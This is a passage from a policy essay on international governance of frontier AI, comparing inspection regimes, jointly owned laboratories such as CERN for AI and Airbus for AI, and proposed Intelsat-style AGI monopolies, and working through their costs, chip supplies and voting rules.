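Around 2000, Iran was running a secret nuclear programme. After Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, the IAEA inspected the sites, found that Iran had violated the NPT and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then negotiations. Under an agreement that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Inspection had given the two sides facts to negotiate over, but it could not keep either side in the agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018 and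 restored its own sanctions, which greatly weakened the agreement.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and it has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran still had not let them inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

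The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's representative, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Whoever is to blame, a state asked to register its data centres might fear giving its enemies a list of targets.

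In Syria, the political body failed. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for violating the convention, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to block stronger measures. Inspections have since resumed under a new government, and the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The previous government never declared the weapons now awaiting destruction, according to Hammoud's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026), a report from Syria's state news agency, and years of inspections had not uncovered them all.

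The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but by November 2024 the OPCW had opened no official investigation. Its members can demand a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

Wasil chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can learn little from them about the many states that have complied for decades. They are still worrying for AI because the United States and China together have more than 80% of the world's AI compute, and either can veto any measure in the Security Council. An inspectorate that relied on the council could punish almost any state except these two, which matter most. Belfield's chip agreement lets exporting states act without the council, but it would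 work much better against Saudi Arabia than against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

### Who would agree to it

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed levels of ability. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The UN Secretary-General made a similar appeal in November.

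An inspectorate limited to these signatories would have few frontier developers to inspect. The signatories still have some leverage, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries without frontier laboratories would make the best inspectors because they have no companies to favour and less reason to steal a rival's methods. It recommends Australia, which hosts 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty and took its stalled text to the UN General Assembly in 1996. The institute concedes that China might not trust an American ally. The test ban is also a mixed precedent. Its monitoring network works, but the treaty has never come into force because several states with nuclear technology, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

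### Whether a treaty should come before a joint laboratory

Some governments and researchers would prefer states to build advanced AI together in a shared laboratory. Wasil points out that the most ambitious version of this plan would ban dangerous research everywhere else, so states would need inspectors to detect secret projects rather than trust one another to stop.

People who want the treaty first also argue that enforcement is scarcer than research. A new laboratory that left its rivals free to continue would start several years behind them and become another competitor. A treaty could set limits for everyone, and experts could fill in the details later. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and specific controls two years later.

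Nuclear history gives less support to putting the treaty first. The IAEA opened 11 years before states signed the NPT, and CERN is older than both. A few willing states can found a laboratory, but an inspectorate needs the consent of the states that have something to inspect. A shared laboratory could also train inspectors, who would otherwise have to learn about frontier models from the companies they were checking. The case for starting with a treaty is therefore strong for a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, but weak for one that only studies safety.

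### The argument that restriction can reduce safety

Any system that denies chips or models to some states will push some of them towards smuggled chips, unapproved tools or suppliers in countries with weaker rules. Inspectors will then see less than before. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access can therefore make AI less safe unless people have a supervised alternative. Countries that obey the restrictions will depend more on foreign cloud companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI uses.

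As evidence for this, Gomes cites American prosecutors' announcement in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Finally, Gomes notes that researchers have cheaply removed the safeguards of both open-weight and closed models through further training, so keeping weights secret does not solve that problem.

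This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions did more harm than good. Smugglers may still get fewer chips through than an open market would have sold. The survey covers office workers who use popular chatbots without permission, so it is weak evidence about states or terrorists. The company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this for weights on a stranger's computer. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce risk when a model's abilities are extreme, and claims only that the benefit may disappear if there is no supervised alternative.

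The proposed alternative is to let models circulate widely but supervise the chips that run them. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and check in regularly with an authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some abilities but keep working. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, and the hardware would prevent unauthorised copies.

That last rule would itself restrict access, because a government could no longer download a frontier model and run it on any machine it chose. That freedom is much of the appeal of open weights for countries that fear a foreign cut-off. The rules would also not cover the millions of AI chips already in use. Gomes replies that old equipment was allowed for years during the phase-out of leaded petrol, while new products met stricter standards. But unlike old cars, today's chips will become more capable,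 because better algorithms will let them train more powerful models than they can now.

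## Laboratories owned jointly by several states

Countries that want a frontier model but cannot afford one alone could develop it together, whereas an inspectorate could only check what OpenAI builds. Most plans for joint development are meant for middle powers, countries with wealth and expertise but far less AI capacity than the United States or China.

The plans are based on two European successes. A "CERN for AI" would be a research institution that member governments run, like the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. An "Airbus for AI" would be a company in which public and private partners make models for people to use, as European manufacturers came together to build airliners.

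### How CERN and Airbus worked

Twelve governments founded CERN in 1954. Members commit for at least seven years and pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN publishes its results and does no military work. Its largest collider started up in 2008, 14 years after the members approved it. The delay did little harm because CERN had no commercial competitors.

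Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German manufacturers, and Spanish and British manufacturers joined later. Governments lent it money to develop new airliners, which it repaid from sales, so taxpayers lost money when an airliner sold badly. According to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), France took the avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. The first Airbus airliner entered service in 1974, and in 2003 the company delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

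An AI laboratory would work under different conditions from either.

| | CERN | Airbus | A frontier AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it makes | Published physics | Airliners | Models that customers reach over a network |
| Who wants it | Physicists | Airlines and air forces | More than a billion people |
| How long the main equipment or product lasts | Decades | Decades | A few years for chips, often months for models |
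| What it keeps secret | Very little | Designs | Weights and training methods |

Tan and colleagues want to copy Airbus, but they acknowledge several of these differences. Many of Airbus's early customers were national airlines, so governments could more or less guarantee some sales. Governments don't have that influence over people choosing a chatbot. Published AI weights can also be downloaded, unlike aircraft. A new AI company can start from them, but its customers can download the same weights and ignore the company.

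### The blueprint for a CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan for the first design. It proposes a laboratory that would make general-purpose AI trustworthy and speed up its use in solving social problems. The laboratory would spend at least a quarter of its computing and staff budgets on basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model, and the rest on training large models, applying them and designing hardware.

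The laboratory's working methods would come more from DARPA, the American defence research agency, than from CERN. A programme director would have three months to refine a plan and defend it before outside experts. If the plan passed, the director would get funding and broad freedom to run the programme for five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept only one programme in ten meeting its goal if the successes were large enough. Universities and companies in many countries would do most of the ordinary work, while the laboratory's own staff would do sensitive work in secure buildings.

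Each member state would appoint one representative to a governing board. Each country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, unlike at CERN, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would choose the executive director and approve the release of powerful models, but it would not handle daily management. Companies could advise the laboratory but would have no vote.

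Two boards of independent experts would assist the governments. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. It would also plan how to tighten the rules once models reached certain abilities, so that members would not have to invent new procedures in a crisis. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on training larger models and releasing them, and would audit safety and security. The governments could overrule both boards, for example by releasing a model despite their warnings.

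Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. The founders would be countries in the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Admitting new members could require a large majority of the founders as well as of all full members. A member that passed secrets to outsiders could lose its vote, its access or its membership. Kenya might become a partial member if it could pay the fee, but the nurse in Nairobi would have no more influence over the laboratory's models than she has over ChatGPT.

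The Centre favours setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the European Union can create for research with private partners. It can take money from the EU, governments and companies, sell products and set its own salaries. Founding an organisation by treaty, as CERN's members did, would probably take years. But with a Joint Undertaking, Canada would be joining a body set up under EU law, which it had no part in making, and might want more of a say than that arrangement offers.

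The laboratory's rules on releasing models would change as the models became more powerful:

1. It would publish the weights of early models for anyone to use.
2. It would license the weights of riskier models to approved companies, which would help pay for the research.
3. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers reach them only over a network.

OpenAI already works the way the laboratory would in the third stage. The public would therefore get the most open access to the least important models, and would depend on the governing board for the rest. That may well be the right precaution, but the laboratory would then differ from a private company mainly in who directed it and where the profits went.

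### What it would cost, and what Europe has started

In 2024, Petropoulos and colleagues estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That averages €10–12 billion a year. Even at $1.20 to the euro, this is less than 2% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend in 2026, and about a tenth of Meta's plan alone.

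This comparison makes the laboratory look weaker than it would be, because those companies also use AI chips to serve more than a billion people and to choose advertisements. The blueprint's figures work out to about €80,000 for each of Nvidia's GB200 chips, including the cost of connecting it. At that price, €25 billion would buy roughly 310,000 chips, equivalent to between 0.7 million and 1.5 million H100s, depending on whether the price is for one processor or for the pair in which Nvidia sells them. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers each used the equivalent of between 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100s. The money would therefore buy a serious laboratory by 2025 standards, but it would arrive over three years while the companies kept expanding. AI chips also last only about four years, so the members would soon have to pay for replacements.

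The European Union has begun with RAISE, a programme for AI in science that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described as a step towards a CERN for AI. The pilot has €107 million, about 0.3% of what the Centre thinks a full laboratory needs.

In *The RAISE trilemma*, a press release from October 2025, the Centre for Future Generations complained that RAISE was pursuing three aims at once: giving university researchers computing time, turning discoveries into products, and building frontier models. The Centre thinks a virtual network with a secretariat suits only the first. Developing products would need managers who could take risks without waiting for governments to agree, but key decisions in RAISE will probably need the support of at least 14 member states. Frontier models would need a team working closely together in one place.

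The Centre has its own laboratory to promote, and a pilot can reasonably try several things before anyone commits billions. Universities would benefit from the computing time even if RAISE never built a frontier model. But the criticism is hard to answer if the EU intends to expand RAISE without changing its structure. The Centre also admits that the third aim would need far more money, and much sooner than the EU's next long-term budget could provide it.

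### A company with national branches

Tan and colleagues doubt that a research institution would make anything people wanted to use. They argue that publicly funded laboratories have trained many models but lack the skills and incentives to turn them into products. National companies have struggled too. ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the chatbot from Mistral, the leading French developer, had less than 4% even in France.

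Tan and colleagues propose a Public AI Company. Each country would choose a national partner, either a private developer such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The partners would share computing power, train base models together and sell them under one brand. Each partner would then adapt the models to its country's languages and laws, own the adapted versions and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare the partners to national airlines, which all buy aircraft from Airbus but fly them under their own flags. Their list of possible members includes Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and several EU countries.

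Work could begin before a treaty is signed. Ten people could build a first product in three months from existing open models, using about 100,000 chip-hours at a cost of around $150,000. That is roughly 1% of the computing time the Apertus project may have used, so it could be enough to adapt a model and test demand but not to train a competitive one. Governments could later buy shares, lend public supercomputers or promise to become customers. Tan helped found Metagov, the non-profit behind the Public AI Inference Utility, which already offers a small version of such a service.

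Private partners bring product experience, but outsiders can buy them. The American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used public supercomputers to develop its models. A joint company would need a rule for what happens to shared model weights if a partner is sold. The brief also leaves open whether the partners would merge, form a cooperative or keep most of their independence. That choice would determine which partners could overrule the others.

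### The Oxford-led blueprint

In the memo led by researchers at Oxford, Abecassis and colleagues combine features of both designs. They would put staff in a few central sites connected to data centres in several countries. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and receive benefits in proportion. Managers would make most decisions so that the partnership did not have to wait for unanimous agreement.

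The economic case for a joint laboratory is that its members can split the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do. If *n* countries share a training cost *F* equally, each pays *F*/*n*. The cost of answering questions grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own users.

The memo projects these costs from past growth, by a factor of 2.4 a year for the most expensive training run and 1.9 a year for the most expensive cluster of chips.

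| Cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Ten countries could split the cost of the 2028 run at $660 million each, which many middle powers could afford. But these prices cover only one run and one cluster, and a developer also pays for failed experiments, several generations of models, and staff. The projections are also uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted that single runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the memo's figure.

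Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide what to do with the model's weights. The partnership could license the weights to members, publish them, run the model centrally or combine these methods. This flexibility makes it easier to recruit partners, but it postpones the decision members are most likely to fight over. If every member received a copy, a government that left could keep using and improving the model. If one country hosted the only copy, its government could cut off the other members, which would then depend on, say, France instead of the United States.

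### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry has started testing a joint approach. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 (AI Alliance, 2026). Its scientific adviser is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The partners are organisations, not states, although the Indian government funds much of the work of one of the most important, a consortium of Indian universities called BharatGen. Other partners include Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York and two AI companies, Flower Labs and Aitomatic.

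Tapestry's partners keep their data and train a shared model by federated learning, sending back only their changes to its weights. In the simplest version of this method, a central computer averages the changes. If *w* is the old set of weights and site *k* changes it by *d*ₖ, the new set is *w* + Σ*p*ₖ*d*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is that site's share of the training. Every site then downloads the new weights and continues training.

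Partners may also build versions of the base model that they fully own. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic said at a planning meeting in Paris that nobody should be able to take these versions away because of a change in strategy. A partner that already has a copy does have this protection, but the project also could not stop that partner from misusing it. A board drawn from the largest contributors will govern the shared part of the project. Someone will have to decide which partners' changes enter the base model, and that person or committee could have a lot of influence over how the model behaves. The changes may also reveal something about the private data behind them, a risk that the project's security group plans to study.

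In the first trial, which ended on 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together. Some of the results were discouraging, and the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* gives them along with the rest:

- When the sites combined their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one. It finished early and had used only a couple of its partner's updates.
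- Sites that lost their connection could carry on training alone.
- Training on material from a particular culture changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

The second result should concern any partnership between rich and poor members, because the sites with the fewest chips may have little effect on the shared model. The last result is more troubling for governments that want a model to reflect their own society, because the model might pass their tests without behaving any differently for their citizens.

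The AI Alliance's project plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, according to the technical site for *Project Tapestry*. A frontier-scale attempt might follow from summer 2027 if partners provide enough money, data and chips. Until then, the project will work with existing open-weight models. BharatGen has nearly 14,000 AI chips, according to Analytics India Magazine's *BharatGen’s ‘Recipe’ for Building a Trillion Parameters Indic Model*, but it apparently needs them for India's own models and has not publicly pledged them to Tapestry. Even if it did, they would provide far less computing power than the smallest of the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to 620,000 H100s.

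### Whether middle powers have enough chips

Abecassis and colleagues count about 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States. Their source misses many machines, but even if it missed nine in ten, the true total would be less than half of what OpenAI alone was using two months later. Many of those chips also belong to companies already using them.

At 40% of its rated speed, the German supercomputer JUPITER could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than three times the estimated total for training GPT-4. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and frontier developers use a great deal of computing on experiments before they start the main training run. JUPITER's other users would also have to stop their work for three months.

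Europe's five planned gigafactories would help more, since together they might have the computing power of a million H100s, about what Meta's frontier laboratory used at the end of 2025. However, the Centre for Future Generations expects member states and businesses to control at least 83% of that capacity. That would leave the EU with at most 170,000 H100-equivalents for a joint laboratory, unless the other owners agreed to add theirs.

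Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership would not need to match American spending. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less money by finding more efficient methods, and a joint laboratory could concentrate on reliability, which hospitals and banks may value more than a slightly higher test score. This is a reasonable strategy for a laboratory with excellent researchers, but as efficient methods spread, companies with ten times as many chips can use them too.

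Nearly all of the chips would also come from American companies, and the partnership would need new ones regularly because chips age quickly. The partnership would direct its own models, but the American government could stop chip exports, so it would have something close to a veto over the partnership's future.

### Sites, contracts and staff

Every member state would want the laboratory's jobs and buildings. The governments planning ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, argued until 2005 over whether to build it in France or Japan. France won, and Japan got a fifth of the research posts while paying about a tenth of the cost. Splitting work between countries also caused trouble at Airbus, decades after its founding. Engineers in Germany and France designed the A380 with different versions of the same software, so the wiring did not fit, and the repairs delayed the aircraft by about two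 years.

The blueprint for a CERN for AI spreads less sensitive research across many countries and keeps the secure work together. This might satisfy enough governments, but it could lead the laboratory to choose programmes for their location. Petropoulos and colleagues admire how the European Space Agency leaves strategy to its council and daily decisions to its director. The agency also gives each country contracts roughly in proportion to what it pays, which keeps members happy but raises costs. Tan and colleagues would avoid permanent national quotas and start with four laboratories at most. A small group can agree more easily but has fewer chips and less money to pool.

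Splitting the work between sites is harder in AI than in aircraft manufacturing. A factory in Wales can finish a wing and send it to Toulouse, whereas sites training one model together must exchange updates throughout the process. Tapestry's first trial suggests that cutting these exchanges makes the model worse, though the trial was small and better methods may reduce this effect.

A joint laboratory would have an advantage in hiring if researchers wanted to work closer to home or for the public. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California long ago and may not want to return. A ranking by citations also largely leaves out the engineers who keep 100,000 chips running, because they seldom publish.

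The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, is a Joint Undertaking of the kind that the Centre recommends. It was legally established only ten months after the Commission proposed it, but LUMI, its large machine in Finland, did not open until 2022, four years later. EuroHPC also applied the EU's ordinary employment rules, although it could have chosen more flexible ones. By the end of 2023 it had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. A joint AI laboratory might recruit more easily if it offered higher salaries, but the governments paying for them would have to accept that a young engineer could earn more than a minister.

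If governments agreed on a laboratory in early 2027 and moved as fast as EuroHPC, its first large machine would open in about 2031. Renting chips would save several years, as Abecassis and colleagues recognise, but it would leave the laboratory dependent on the cloud companies it was meant to replace.

### What a model behind the frontier is worth

A middle power can also get advanced AI by buying access to American models, downloading open-weight ones or supporting a national company. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who writes about middle powers, doubts that they can catch up with the frontier. He would prefer them to secure access to the leading models and become indispensable in some part of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands already has this kind of bargaining power through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. But ASML took decades to build, and most countries have nothing like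 it. The United States has also influenced what ASML sells, partly because its machines contain American parts.

People who want an inspectorate set up first also argue that a new frontier laboratory would add another competitor to a dangerous race. Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite effect, because a well-run public laboratory could attract researchers who care about safety and push companies to improve.

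They also argue that a partnership would gain influence even without leading the field. A country that could fall back on its own model would have less to fear from a foreign supplier's threat to cut it off. The partnership's model would add less protection if the country could download a comparable one for free.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best American model is worth €10 billion a year to a country and the best open-weight model is worth €7 billion. A cut-off would cost the country €3 billion a year. If a joint laboratory's model were worth €8 billion, the loss would fall to €2 billion. Ten such members would together lose €10 billion a year less in a cut-off, which is roughly what the Centre's laboratory would cost them. But they would pay that every year and benefit only when someone cut them off or used the threat to win concessions.

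The calculation changes if good open-weight models stop appearing. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press developers not to release weights once the models become dangerous enough. If the best available download were then worth only €4 billion, the joint model would reduce each country's possible loss from €6 billion to €2 billion. A joint laboratory therefore makes most sense as insurance against losing access to both American and Chinese models. Europeans lost some American models in June, when Washington cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they could still use other companies' models.

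The memo is less consistent about how good the joint model must be. It describes diplomatic and economic benefits from a partnership that never takes the lead, but also concludes that only models competitive with the frontier would protect members from dependence. Both claims can be true if "competitive" means a few months behind the frontier. Foreign negotiators would know that a model two years behind was less useful than the free alternatives for most purposes.

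Members would then have to decide when to stop. Abecassis and colleagues note that the data centres, datasets and trained staff would keep some of their value if the laboratory fell short. Tan and colleagues want clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company misses them. That conflicts with the long commitments that made CERN stable, because researchers may not move across the world for a job that a bad year could end. Governments have also made joint projects too hard to leave. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde under a treaty with no withdrawal clause. When a new British government wanted to cancel it two years later, its lawyers warned that France could sue. The two countries finished the aircraft at many times the original estimate, and only their own national airlines bought it.

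## A single international developer with weighted votes

A laboratory run by middle powers would compete with existing developers. Under a more radical proposal, a single international organisation would build frontier models, and its members would forbid everyone else to train them. Governments discussed a similar monopoly for atomic energy in 1946, and in 1964 the United States and its allies created one for communications satellites.

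### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote much of its report. The committee doubted that inspectors could stop governments with their own uranium plants from making bombs in secret. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still run research reactors and power stations under licence. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that the plan relied more on this ownership than on inspection.

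A country might still seize the plants on its territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries in a "strategic balance". A seizure would warn the other countries, which would still have plants on their own soil to respond with.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) pointed out that a monopoly makes inspection easier, because any dangerous plant that the Authority does not run is illegal, whatever its stated purpose. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. He wanted swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

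Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan had several fatal problems. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to making an opponent show both of his cards before deciding whether to play on. Inspections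 thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, but it mattered little, since other countries could go to war with a violator without the Security Council's permission.

According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Ten years later, it and the United States had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

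A monopoly on AI would face some different problems. Governments owned nearly all nuclear technology in 1946, but private companies now own most AI chips. The Authority's control depended on uranium being rare, and by the 1950s prospectors had found that it was not. An AI monopoly would likewise depend on advanced chips remaining hard to make.

### Intelsat

The satellite monopoly Intelsat succeeded for a time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how it began. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. But it wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and it needed other governments to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network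 mainly for rich countries.

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, and divided its shares equally between telecommunications companies and the public. Two years later the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement to create the organisation that became Intelsat. Members paid for the satellites and owned them jointly, COMSAT managed the system, and outside companies did the engineering. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969.

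Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the American share as 61.0%, and with that figure the founders' shares add up to exactly 100%. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, so the founders would keep at least 83% of their original shares. The United States was therefore guaranteed at least 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but 60.1 × 0.83 is only 49.9, which would have allowed the United States to lose its majority.

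The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the total votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, and the Europeans could no longer block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

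The European governments accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973. It limited any board member to 40% of the votes and divided the excess equally among the others. Important decisions needed the support of either four board members holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the board. A country with 40% could therefore block a two-thirds majority, but a nearly unanimous board could overrule it.

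The monopoly had depended on American rockets. From 1965 the American government refused to launch communications satellites from the United States for anyone except Intelsat. Europe then developed its own rocket, and a European organisation launched a competing satellite in 1983. By the mid-1980s the American share of the votes had fallen to 24%, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*. The United States, which had created the monopoly, opened it to competition in November 1984, when Reagan (1984) declared that the American national interest required satellite systems separate from Intelsat. Fibre-optic cables later took much of the telephone traffic, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

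### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) adapts the early Intelsat model. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, a higher bar than many authors set. He presents his proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, but it would not be a founder because including it might discourage China from joining later. The founding countries have about 9% of the world's people. MacAskill admits that this arrangement is unjust to everyone else, but thinks it may be the only realistic alternative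 to control by one country.

Members would invest in the project and agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founders' territory. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

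One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version, any two of three people can recover a secret number, say 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7. A single point could lie on a line that crosses the axis anywhere, so it reveals nothing. For six of nine, the line becomes a curve:

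y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, and finding it takes six points. The founders would probably share the key to the weights this way, rather than the weights themselves, because the weights fill enormous files.

Countries that stayed out of the project but did not train forbidden models would be "in good standing". They could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

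These countries would share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every UN member outside the nine founders qualified, Kenya would get about 0.07%. For every $100 billion of profit, it would receive some $65 million, or a little over a dollar per person. It would not have a seat on the board, because only countries that have contributed more than 1% of the investment get one. The nurse in Nairobi could probably use the project's models, but her government would have no real say over them.

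MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the American government alone | Limits any one country's power, is more legitimate, is likelier to share benefits, and may have a larger lead over rivals | More bureaucratic, with more people and governments who could leak secrets |
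| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time to deal with dangers, and perhaps better security | Concentrates power and may reduce innovation |
| A UN project | Easier to achieve, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China |

He tentatively prefers the international project to all three, but he is least sure that it is better than well-regulated companies. Bostrom would keep those companies in private hands and open to shareholders around the world.

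### Counting the votes

Votes would follow equity. The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

Major decisions, such as whether to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. If all of the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders' 15% would be just enough, though the United States could also seek votes from the remaining countries. But some of the equity carries no votes, which makes the American share of the votes larger. The proposal is unclear about whether countries in good standing could vote with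 the 10% reserved for them.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | American share of votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| Countries | No | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

If the reserved equity carries votes, companies and individuals would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points before the United States could act alone. Unless unsold equity counted in some way, the United States could also act alone on the first day, before anyone had bought any points. It would start with two-thirds of the votes, just as the project was choosing its first developer and setting the rules for its models.

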